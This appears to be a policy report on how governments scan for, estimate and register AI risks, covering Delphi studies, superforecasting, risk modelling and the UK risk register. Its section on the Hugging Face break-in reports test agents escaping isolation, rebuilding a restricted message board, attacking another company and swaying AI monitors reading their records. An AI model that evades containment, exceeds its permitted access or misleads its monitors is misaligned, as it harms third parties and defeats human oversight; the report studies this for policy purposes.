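A scan starts with a question that sets its scope. The Toolkit warns that a study of the future of the car may miss wider changes in how people travel. Similarly, a 2023 scan on "the future of chatbots" could easily have missed AI agents. The Toolkit also recommends looking 10, 20 or more years ahead. That horizon suits planning for roads and pensions, but an AI team probably needs a separate list of risks for the next twelve months.

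Scanners then collect signals from scientific papers, patents, trade journals, incident reports, foreign newspapers, social media and interviews with experts. The Toolkit suggests starting with no more than ten scanners. Each writes about a page a week on one development and why it matters, so ten scanners produce about sixty pages in six weeks. They should include ideas that seem irrelevant and trace each development to its original source. Someone has to remove duplicates, since ten news stories about one company's press release count as one signal. The team sorts what remains by likelihood and impact, discusses it and puts perhaps four to eight items in its report.

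Sorting by likelihood can remove the items a scan is meant to find, because a new danger has little evidence behind it and so tends to look unlikely. The Toolkit therefore tells teams to keep some unlikely items with a high impact. Academic panels also score novelty. For *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, twenty experts scored 81 issues from 1 to 1,000. The top score was reserved for little-known issues likely to have substantial effects, and a well-known issue scored 1 however serious it was, so a panel using this scale in 2026 would give AI-enabled cyberattacks a very low score. Such scores suit a search for new risks, but a finance ministry that used them to set budgets would neglect the risks it already knows about.

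*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to biotechnology. Its 38 participants, from 13 countries, proposed 83 issues. They scored each one anonymously for likelihood, impact and novelty, and said whether they had heard of it before. They then discussed the top 41 at a workshop, scored them again and kept 20. The procedure resembles a Delphi study with a meeting between the scoring rounds. Kemp and colleagues did not rank the final 20, because a ranking based on small differences in score would have suggested more precision than the method has.

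One issue Kemp and colleagues expected to matter within five years was the "cloud lab", a company that uses robots to run experiments for customers over the internet and might not ask what the experiments are for. They warned that biosecurity guidelines for such companies were inadequate. The 2025 trial, in which few novices completed laboratory work by hand with or without AI, is less reassuring for governments if people without practical skills can pay a company to do the work. A health ministry could respond by requiring these companies to check their customers and orders.

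Software can collect some of the signals. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes automated searches as systematic and comprehensive, but they depend on well-chosen keywords, and a new issue may not have a name yet. People can also report things that have not appeared online. Tse finds that AI tools underrate recent and local events, which their training data barely cover. His team uses AI mainly to analyse signals that people have found.

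### How often scans have been right

The best evidence comes from *Ten Years On*, in which the team behind a 2009 conservation scan checked what had become of the 15 issues it identified. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar result from health care, where a long-running Delphi study was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

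Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects, which is a good record for topics chosen because few people knew about them. But the sample is small, and the people who ran the scan also checked it. The figure also doesn't show how much the panel missed. To find that out, someone would have to list the decade's most important developments in conservation without looking at the scan, then count how many were on it. For catastrophic risks, that count matters more than the first figure, because one missed pandemic could do far more harm than many wasted reviews.

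Panels can also pick the right issue and get the date wrong. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues listed vaccine and drug platforms that developers could adapt quickly to a new pandemic, but placed them more than ten years away. Less than three years later, developers were using such platforms to make COVID-19 vaccines. The panel did better on human genome editing, which it expected within five years. A Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018.

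The results depend heavily on who is on the panel. Half of the participants in the 2020 biotechnology scan had not taken part in the 2017 one, and the two lists differed substantially. Kemp and colleagues attribute the difference to the new members, a broader definition of the field and new research. They also acknowledge that industry and policymakers were under-represented. Having too few industry members would be a serious gap in an AI scan, because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. Inviting them would make the panel better informed, but they may be unable to share what they know, and they have an interest in which risks are reported to the government.

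### Lists of known risks and past incidents

To avoid rediscovering known risks, analysts need to know what others have already described. The AI Risk Repository is the main tool for this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository drew 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and that most of the risks fitted into 24 subdomains. A government team can compare its plans with these subdomains to see which ones it has not considered.

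The number of entries under a heading is a poor measure of the size of the danger. Authors copy from one another, so fifty entries on biased hiring software may come from a few original studies. The compilers also filed each risk under one heading even where it fitted several. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could go under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. More fundamentally, the repository contains only risks someone has already written about. A reader can use it to check a plan for gaps, but not to find a danger that all 74 frameworks overlooked.

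Incident databases cover events that have happened. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public reports of harm and near-harm involving AI systems, many of them from the news. Analysts can use these records to see how real failures unfold, which they can't learn from a list of imagined risks. But an event can be included only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and makes it public. The databases are therefore likely to cover harms with visible victims, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, better than failed safeguards inside companies. A rise in entries may also mean only that journalists have become more interested.

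### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack vulnerable software and had deliberately turned off some safeguards. It had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. According to METR's findings, as reported in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the agents found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

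Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that observers called this incident the first real case of loss of control, though the immediate harm was limited. The incident does not meet the definition used here, because Hugging Face's security team found the intrusion and shut it down.

Warnings of this general kind had been published for some time. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments' nominees had seen in draft, included loss of control among its risks. In 2025, RAND published its exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox*, Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario that the security industry had long expected.

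These warnings deserve only modest credit, because with 1,725 risks in the repository, almost any AI accident will match one of them. The heading "dangerous capabilities" alone covers deception, cyberattack and AI systems that spread themselves, whether the cause is a criminal, a malfunction or a system pursuing the wrong goal. A warning is more useful if a particular person can learn from it what to do differently, and a company can't learn from "AI may escape human control" which of its tests to change.

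AISI's April and May results, on a model attacking a simulated company network, were more specific. The British government responded with its letter to business leaders, which addressed companies that might be attacked. The letter did not cover how an AI developer isolates its own tests, which is where the July attack began.

The most specific signals appeared inside OpenAI. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising. ITPro reports that their messages overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff investigated and restricted the service, but did not realise how large the problem was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that the agents later rebuilt their message board. The company has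 since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face also discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July, after reporting it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day.

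Outages are common and most have ordinary causes, so this one is easier to recognise as a warning now than it was at the time. Judging the security staff fairly would require knowing how many similar faults they investigated that year and found to be harmless.

Some public warnings about AI have also been followed by little evidence of harm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The worry was reasonable, and later models did make deceptive text cheap to produce, but a government that had passed an emergency law over GPT-2 would have acted on the wrong model. Anyone who counts only the warnings that preceded the July attack will greatly overestimate how well AI researchers predict accidents.

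A larger panel of outside experts would not have helped much, because the outage and the investigation were not public. Requiring developers to report such events would have been more likely to help. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting is voluntary. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents of their own only afterwards, so a database compiled in June would have contained none of the three.

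The public record is still uneven. OpenAI let METR investigate only the week of the attack. METR's report on that week is 91 pages, while OpenAI's account of the whole two months is 38. METR's staff used AI models to help them read the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the models were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. Analysts who use AI to search for signs of misbehaviour in other AI systems will have to check the AI's conclusions carefully.

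### From noticing to acting

New Zealand's planning before COVID-19 is a better-documented example of a government making little use of a warning. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, call the pandemic a "black elephant", a disaster that experts widely predicted and that people ignored or avoided discussing. Scientists had described coronaviruses as a time bomb after SARS, but New Zealand planned for influenza. Its decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be their most effective measures.

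Boyd and Wilson suggest several reasons why governments neglect some risks. Departments are busy with daily work and pay less attention to problems that fall between them. Ministers face elections every few years. For many risks that affect several departments, nobody is accountable. Recchia and Belfield add that a country pays the full cost of preparing for a global risk while everyone benefits, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. These explanations seem more convincing than a shortage of information. Officials in Singapore have had scenario workshops for years and a national scanning programme since 2004, yet Civil Service College's *Thinking About the Future* asks why they still fail to respond to warnings of a crisis.

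Part of the answer may lie in what happens to a finished scan. Tse says that his team's signals go into research projects, presentations and training, and that groups of signals can alert other government teams, but nobody is obliged to respond. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) reported that, after a review in 2013, Britain gave ultimate responsibility for scanning across government to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Someone that senior can order departments to act, but has little time to follow up an odd report about an AI agent.

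It would be more practical to give each item on the short list to an official who runs the relevant policy. That official would have to say by a set date what the department will do, or why it will do nothing. The department might commission a test, or choose a signpost, an observable event that would prompt a review. The Toolkit recommends involving decision-makers from the start instead of handing them a finished report. Early involvement should make such replies easier to get.

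The response should also be small enough that a false alarm wastes little time or money. If three issues in fifteen come to nothing, as in the 2009 conservation scan, a department can still spend a few weeks on each of the fifteen, but it could not build a stockpile or write a new law for them all. For cloud labs, officials could begin by asking the companies how they check their customers, and consider a legal requirement only if the answers were poor.

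## How do experts put probabilities on AI catastrophes, and what are the numbers worth?

A department can pay for serious preparation against only some of the risks that a horizon scan identifies. To choose among them, officials often ask experts how likely each one is to end in disaster. For most AI risks, the answers are largely judgements. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published a Delphi study that collected such judgements from 272 experts in 37 countries.

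### The 2026 Delphi study

From September to November 2025, the experts considered 24 risks, the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Before the later rounds, the researchers showed participants charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries, and participants could then revise their answers.

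The researchers turned each spread of points into a single severity score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which an expert puts 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The five risks with the highest average scores were these:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
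|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, they still put five risks at 11% or more: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). They put none below 5%.

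The percentages are more useful than the scores for planning for catastrophes. Three risks share a score of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points, because the scores also include milder harm.

The result for power centralisation is awkward for governments because the European and Californian lists leave it out. But the category includes both an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and a small group holding power that no one can check, and an expert could rate it highly while thinking only of unfair distribution.

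The panel also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers of general-purpose models and governments as the most responsible for addressing them. It judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors. One expert objected that blaming governments for AI risks was like blaming judges for crimes. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that the disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values.

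### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

In the study, an event counted as catastrophic if it caused any of ten kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state and the collapse of democracy worldwide. Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have had quite different events in mind.

The thresholds also differ widely in severity. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equal implies a value of $100,000 per life. Luca Righetti equated $100 billion with 12,000 deaths in his estimate of bioterrorism risk. At that rate, a million deaths would be worth more than $8 trillion, about 80 times the financial threshold. The infrastructure example, "multiple countries without power", read literally, includes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day.

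Experts' written comments suggest that some did use the lower thresholds. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. That figure is not on the scale, but it equals $100 billion divided by five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries lost a year's work, the loss would reach the catastrophic level even if AI had made society as a whole better off. Anyone who counts such losses will think a catastrophe very likely or already under way, but emergency planners usually mean something else by "catastrophe".

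It is also unclear whether the experts estimated the harm that AI adds or all harm in which AI plays some part. One expert asked about this during the study. Vasco Grilo raised a similar question in a comment on a post by one of the researchers, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. He suggested that AI might not have increased the risks, but might have become associated with all of them because people now use it almost everywhere. Without an answer, a government can't tell how much of a 21% risk it could remove by regulating AI.

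Some of these problems came from a reasonable correction to the financial threshold. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot with six experts because existing damage already exceeded that amount. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to build a better scale. A health ministry cannot get the chance of a million deaths from the current results.

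### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a study of its risks, and to claim expertise in the risks that worry them most. The researchers say both effects may have raised the estimates.

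Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk to qualify. Most of those who gave a location (79%) were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government, so the people who know most about unreleased models or government plans had little influence on the averages.

Fifty-eight of the 272 experts (21%) did not complete all three rounds. That is a modest loss for such a long survey, but it could matter if those who left were mostly sceptics. The paper does not compare the answers of those who left with everyone else's. It also does not report how far answers moved between rounds, although revision is the main reason to run a Delphi study instead of an ordinary survey. Comments show that some experts changed their minds after reading others' reasons, while others refused to. The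 survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so another team could calculate how much the answers changed.

A 95% interval, such as the 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, shows how much the average might change if the researchers drew another sample of similar experts. It does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range, because the whole group could be wrong in the same direction. An average can also hide disagreement. If 80 out of 100 experts answered 5% and the other 20 answered 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, although no expert gave that answer. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

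MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, claims that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action, citing American dam safety guidelines. But engineers can inspect a dam and study dams that have failed. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a reference level. They also say that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel's average was 20%. The results are a good reason to examine a risk closely, but they can't show that it has crossed a legal or engineering limit.

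### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

Eighteen risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%, but the sum isn't a valid overall probability because the risks overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators have no power to stop it, and criminals use the model to hack and shut down a continent's banks. That one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

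Experts handled overlap between risks in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure because they counted its consequences under other risks. Both approaches are defensible, but a ranking that mixes them partly reflects how each expert counted overlapping harms.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If every catastrophe fell under all 18 headings, the chance would be no higher than the largest estimate for any one risk, 21.5%. A minister who wants to know the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have to ask a panel directly.

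### Superforecasters and domain experts

Experts know their subject, but few have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore brought them together with superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

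Participants debated for months and earned rewards for persuasive arguments, yet the two groups stayed far apart. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a second, smaller FRI project, which paired people worried about AI with sceptics for several weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The estimate an official received could therefore differ more than a hundredfold depending on which group they consulted.

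The tournament's figures look even further from those in the Delphi study. According to Saeri and colleagues, comparable forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those were for around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million deaths or a financial loss. Much of the difference may come from the definitions, but finding out how much would require asking the same people both questions.

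FRI has since checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI, superforecasters more so than experts.

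This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over specialists on what AI will be able to do. It matters less for forecasts of harm, since a forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that governments and companies will contain the damage. FRI found no clear link between how accurate people's short-term forecasts had been and how worried they were about the long term.

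In a later, narrower study in 2025, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team before 2030, but tests soon indicated that one OpenAI had released in April 2025 already could.

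The experts therefore have to either accept the higher risk or decide that the written test was a poor indicator of danger. It may have been a poor one, since novices with AI models in the 2025 laboratory trial were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. Some experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be good at helping a beginner do laboratory work.

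This study is still more useful to officials than most forecasts. It concerns one kind of event, with a clear threshold and a stated condition, and it includes the effect of a policy. The experts estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

A yearly risk of 1.5% is about 7% over five years. The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm over the same period, even though its threshold for deaths was ten times higher. The panels were different and the Delphi figure covers more kinds of attack, but the comparison supports the suspicion that many Delphi experts were thinking about financial losses.

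### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Many estimates of catastrophe depend on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and these forecasts have the same problems. In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which methods work. They mention one attempt to build a record of such forecasts, FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025. FRI questions the same experts repeatedly so that researchers can compare their earlier answers with what happened.

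Experts' estimates depend heavily on definitions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the second requires companies to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption in both cases. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task better than people would need 69 more years before they could do every job, so the wording probably accounts for most of the difference. Sarma and colleagues also report that rephrasing the question can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

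Clearer definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

They take some confidence from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all having moved towards earlier dates. But agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods are independent. Survey respondents read the forecasting models, traders read the surveys, and all of them see the same product launches. If a run of impressive AI releases led everyone to overestimate the pace of progress, all the methods could move towards earlier dates together.

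Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios, and also recommend observable signposts. For example, governments that plan on a late arrival of AGI should reconsider if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects without help, or if they automate more than half of AI research. Governments can wait for different evidence for different policies. A safety rule might depend on what new models can do, while worker retraining schemes can respond to actual job losses.

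They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how a risk would change if a government made a particular investment. FRI's estimate for DNA screening is a good example. Few other forecasts in this field would help an official choose between two measures.

### Multiplying along a threat model

Quantitative risk modelling is meant to make such estimates easier to check. Analysts take a threat model, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

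Suppose a health service wants to know the chance that criminals will use AI to do £2 billion of damage to its hospitals in the next five years. Analysts might estimate the steps like this:

- a criminal group obtains a capable model without its safeguards: 50%
- having done so, it attacks the hospital network: 40%
- having attacked, it takes control of the network: 30%
- having taken control, it does £2 billion of damage: 20%

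The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

If every estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the third step should be 45% instead of 30%, for instance. None of these errors is large for a judgement about criminals, but together they multiply the result by 1.5^4, or about five, so the true chance is 6.1%. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the true chance is 0.24%. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one.

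That is the worst case. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the result will typically be off by a factor of a little over two. But errors are often related: an analyst who overrates AI will probably overrate it at each step.

The steps may also depend on each other, in which case multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with a 50% chance of taking control and then a 35% chance of doing the full damage, while the other half have chances of 10% and 5%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, which multiply to 6%, but the correct figure for the two steps together is 9%, because most of the groups that take control are skilled and so more likely to do the full damage. This raises the overall risk from 1.2% to 1.8%. Analysts who leave out whole routes to the same harm, such as an attack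 through a software supplier, will also underestimate the risk.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It built nine models of different attacks and broke each into steps. It asked experts how an AI system with a given score on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It then ran simulations that drew values at random from the experts' ranges to show how uncertainty at each step affected the overall estimate. It also used language models as simulated experts, which is cheaper than consulting people. But simulated experts based on one model may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

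The models link test scores to estimated damage, which few other methods attempt. The link is still a judgement, and the tests differ from real networks in the same ways as AISI's simulated networks. But the models give a government a record of where the judgement lies. If the head of a cyber agency thinks the estimate for one step is wrong, the analysts can change it and see whether the total changes much.

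Readers can scrutinise Righetti's bioterrorism estimate in the same way. Its figure for uplift has a thirtyfold range, which more careful work on the other steps cannot narrow, so money for better evidence should go first to trials that measure uplift.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They set out their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

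They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but AI has never caused an extinction, and comparisons with other technologies or species are too loose. A physicist can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is subjective judgement, which they think produces guesses that look more precise than they are. Their evidence includes the gap between experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament.

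They argue that a good record on other questions tells us little about a forecaster's skill with very rare events. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gave it a 0.01% chance gets a penalty of almost zero. The scores are nearly the same, although the first forecast was a hundred times higher. It would take hundreds of similar questions to see who was right, and there is only one question about human extinction.

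A tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any policy. Restricting AI might carry dangers too, for instance if it slowed work on defences against pandemics, and nobody has reliable probabilities for those dangers either.

One reply is that people who avoid numbers still make the same judgements, only less openly. The blogger Scott Alexander argued along these lines in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A minister who calls a risk "remote" and declines to spend money on it has made an estimate that nobody can check. This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute that the numbers are accurate enough to decide between policies.

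A stronger reply is that many decisions concern events that are smaller and better understood than extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates for cybercrime, for example, can be based partly on past cases. Sarma and colleagues find that some of the data behind AGI forecasts, such as trends in computing power and investment, is informative. Narayanan and Kapoor aim their objection mainly at estimates of extinction risk, and it is much weaker against a forecast of next year's losses from ransomware.

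A rough estimate may also be good enough if the measure is cheap. The £20 million backup systems for hospitals in the earlier example were worth buying if the probability of an attack was above 2%. The calculation gave a range from 0.24% to 6.1%, which includes 2%, so it doesn't show whether the systems are worth buying. If they cost £2 million, they would be worth buying above 0.2%. The whole range is above that, so the health service could buy them without a more precise estimate.

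Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by different reasoning. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Better hospital backups would qualify, since ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. But a permanent ban on open-weight models would place a heavy burden on researchers and small companies, which would be hard to justify if the danger turned out to be slight. A government needs good probabilities more when considering such a ban than when buying backups, and is much less likely to have them.

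## How do national risk registers treat AI?

Many governments already use rough probabilities to decide what to prepare for. They record these in a risk register, a list of risks usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The United Kingdom's register, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the government publishes a version of it as the *National Risk Register*. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to plant pests. It discusses AI in its introductory chapters but does not include it among the 89 risks.

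### How the register works

Each risk belongs to a lead department, whose officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario from the 2026 edition in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software. The company can no longer see or control its equipment, recovery could take several months, and some people die.

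The department then estimates how likely the scenario is. For accidents and natural hazards, it uses data, models and expert judgement to estimate the chance of at least one such event in five years. For attacks, the period is two years, because threats from people change faster. Officials assess the attackers' intent and ability, and the target's weaknesses.

They score the impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one number. Likelihood and impact both run from 1 to 5:

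| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Eight standing panels of outside experts challenge the assessments. Officials then place each risk on a matrix by likelihood and impact. According to an older Cabinet Office document on the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, planners used the matrix to identify the most serious risks, which were likely to need their own plans, and the milder ones, whose consequences general plans could cover.

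These scales work well for floods and train crashes but hide differences between the very worst events. An attack that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 500,000 both get a 5 for deaths. The score also depends mainly on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Under the older method, officials noted which risks were linked but scored only single events. If criminals used AI to attack hospitals, banks and water companies in the same week, the register would have had an entry for each attack but no score for all three together.

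### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, events that may need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change is also classed as a chronic risk. The register has entries for the floods and heatwaves that climate change makes worse, but not for climate change itself.

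In July 2025 the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 chronic risks and is separate from the national risk register. Officials did not give the risks probabilities because they thought scoring them this way worked less well for lasting, interconnected problems. Instead, they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

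The four pages on AI cover biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. They mention biological weapons only in a diagram of links to other risks, and they omit loss of control.

The chronic label changes what officials have to do. The UK government (2025) says in its Resilience Action Plan that it tends to handle chronic risks through strategy and policy, and acute ones through emergency response. For example, it may respond to AI by funding AISI, which could prevent harm. But a chronic risk has no quantified worst-case scenario, so a hospital manager cannot use it to work out how many days without computers to plan for.

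The chronic label also affects how often officials revise their assessment. They update the classified assessment of acute risks several times a year, but the government plans to publish the next *Chronic Risks Analysis* before the end of this Parliament, possibly as late as 2029. The current one came out before any model had completed AISI's simulated network attack, and a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI is probably changing faster than any of the other 25 risks in the analysis, which makes it a poor place for the government's main public assessment of AI.

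The arrangement is still reasonable for misuse of AI. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers, patients face much the same emergency whether or not the criminals used AI. The UK government's 2026 guide also says that departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, make each acute risk worse. If AI makes cyberattacks easier to launch, the departments responsible should therefore raise the likelihood scores for those attacks.

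Loss of control fits less well, because the public register lists no acute risk of that kind that AI could worsen. Officials score an attack partly by the attacker's intent, but nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A department assessing a similar event would have to decide whether it was an attack, which is assessed over two years, or an accident, which is assessed over five.

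The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out that the 2023 register did not list AI among its acute risks, although AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the government kept all the risks under review, and that the science department had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not commit to including loss of control in the next edition, and he did not describe the scenarios or say how likely the department thought they were.

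The next edition came out in July. Defence Online (2026) reports that the additions included cyberattacks on water and police systems, large IT failures and interference in democracy. The register still classified AI as a chronic risk. It contains no loss-of-control scenario that councils or hospitals could use for planning. The classified version may contain more, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public one.

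### The cut-offs for inclusion

The Cabinet Office document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published sets out which risks qualified for the classified assessment. The event had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. The document mistakenly gives this percentage as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. An attack could qualify without a probability estimate if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable.

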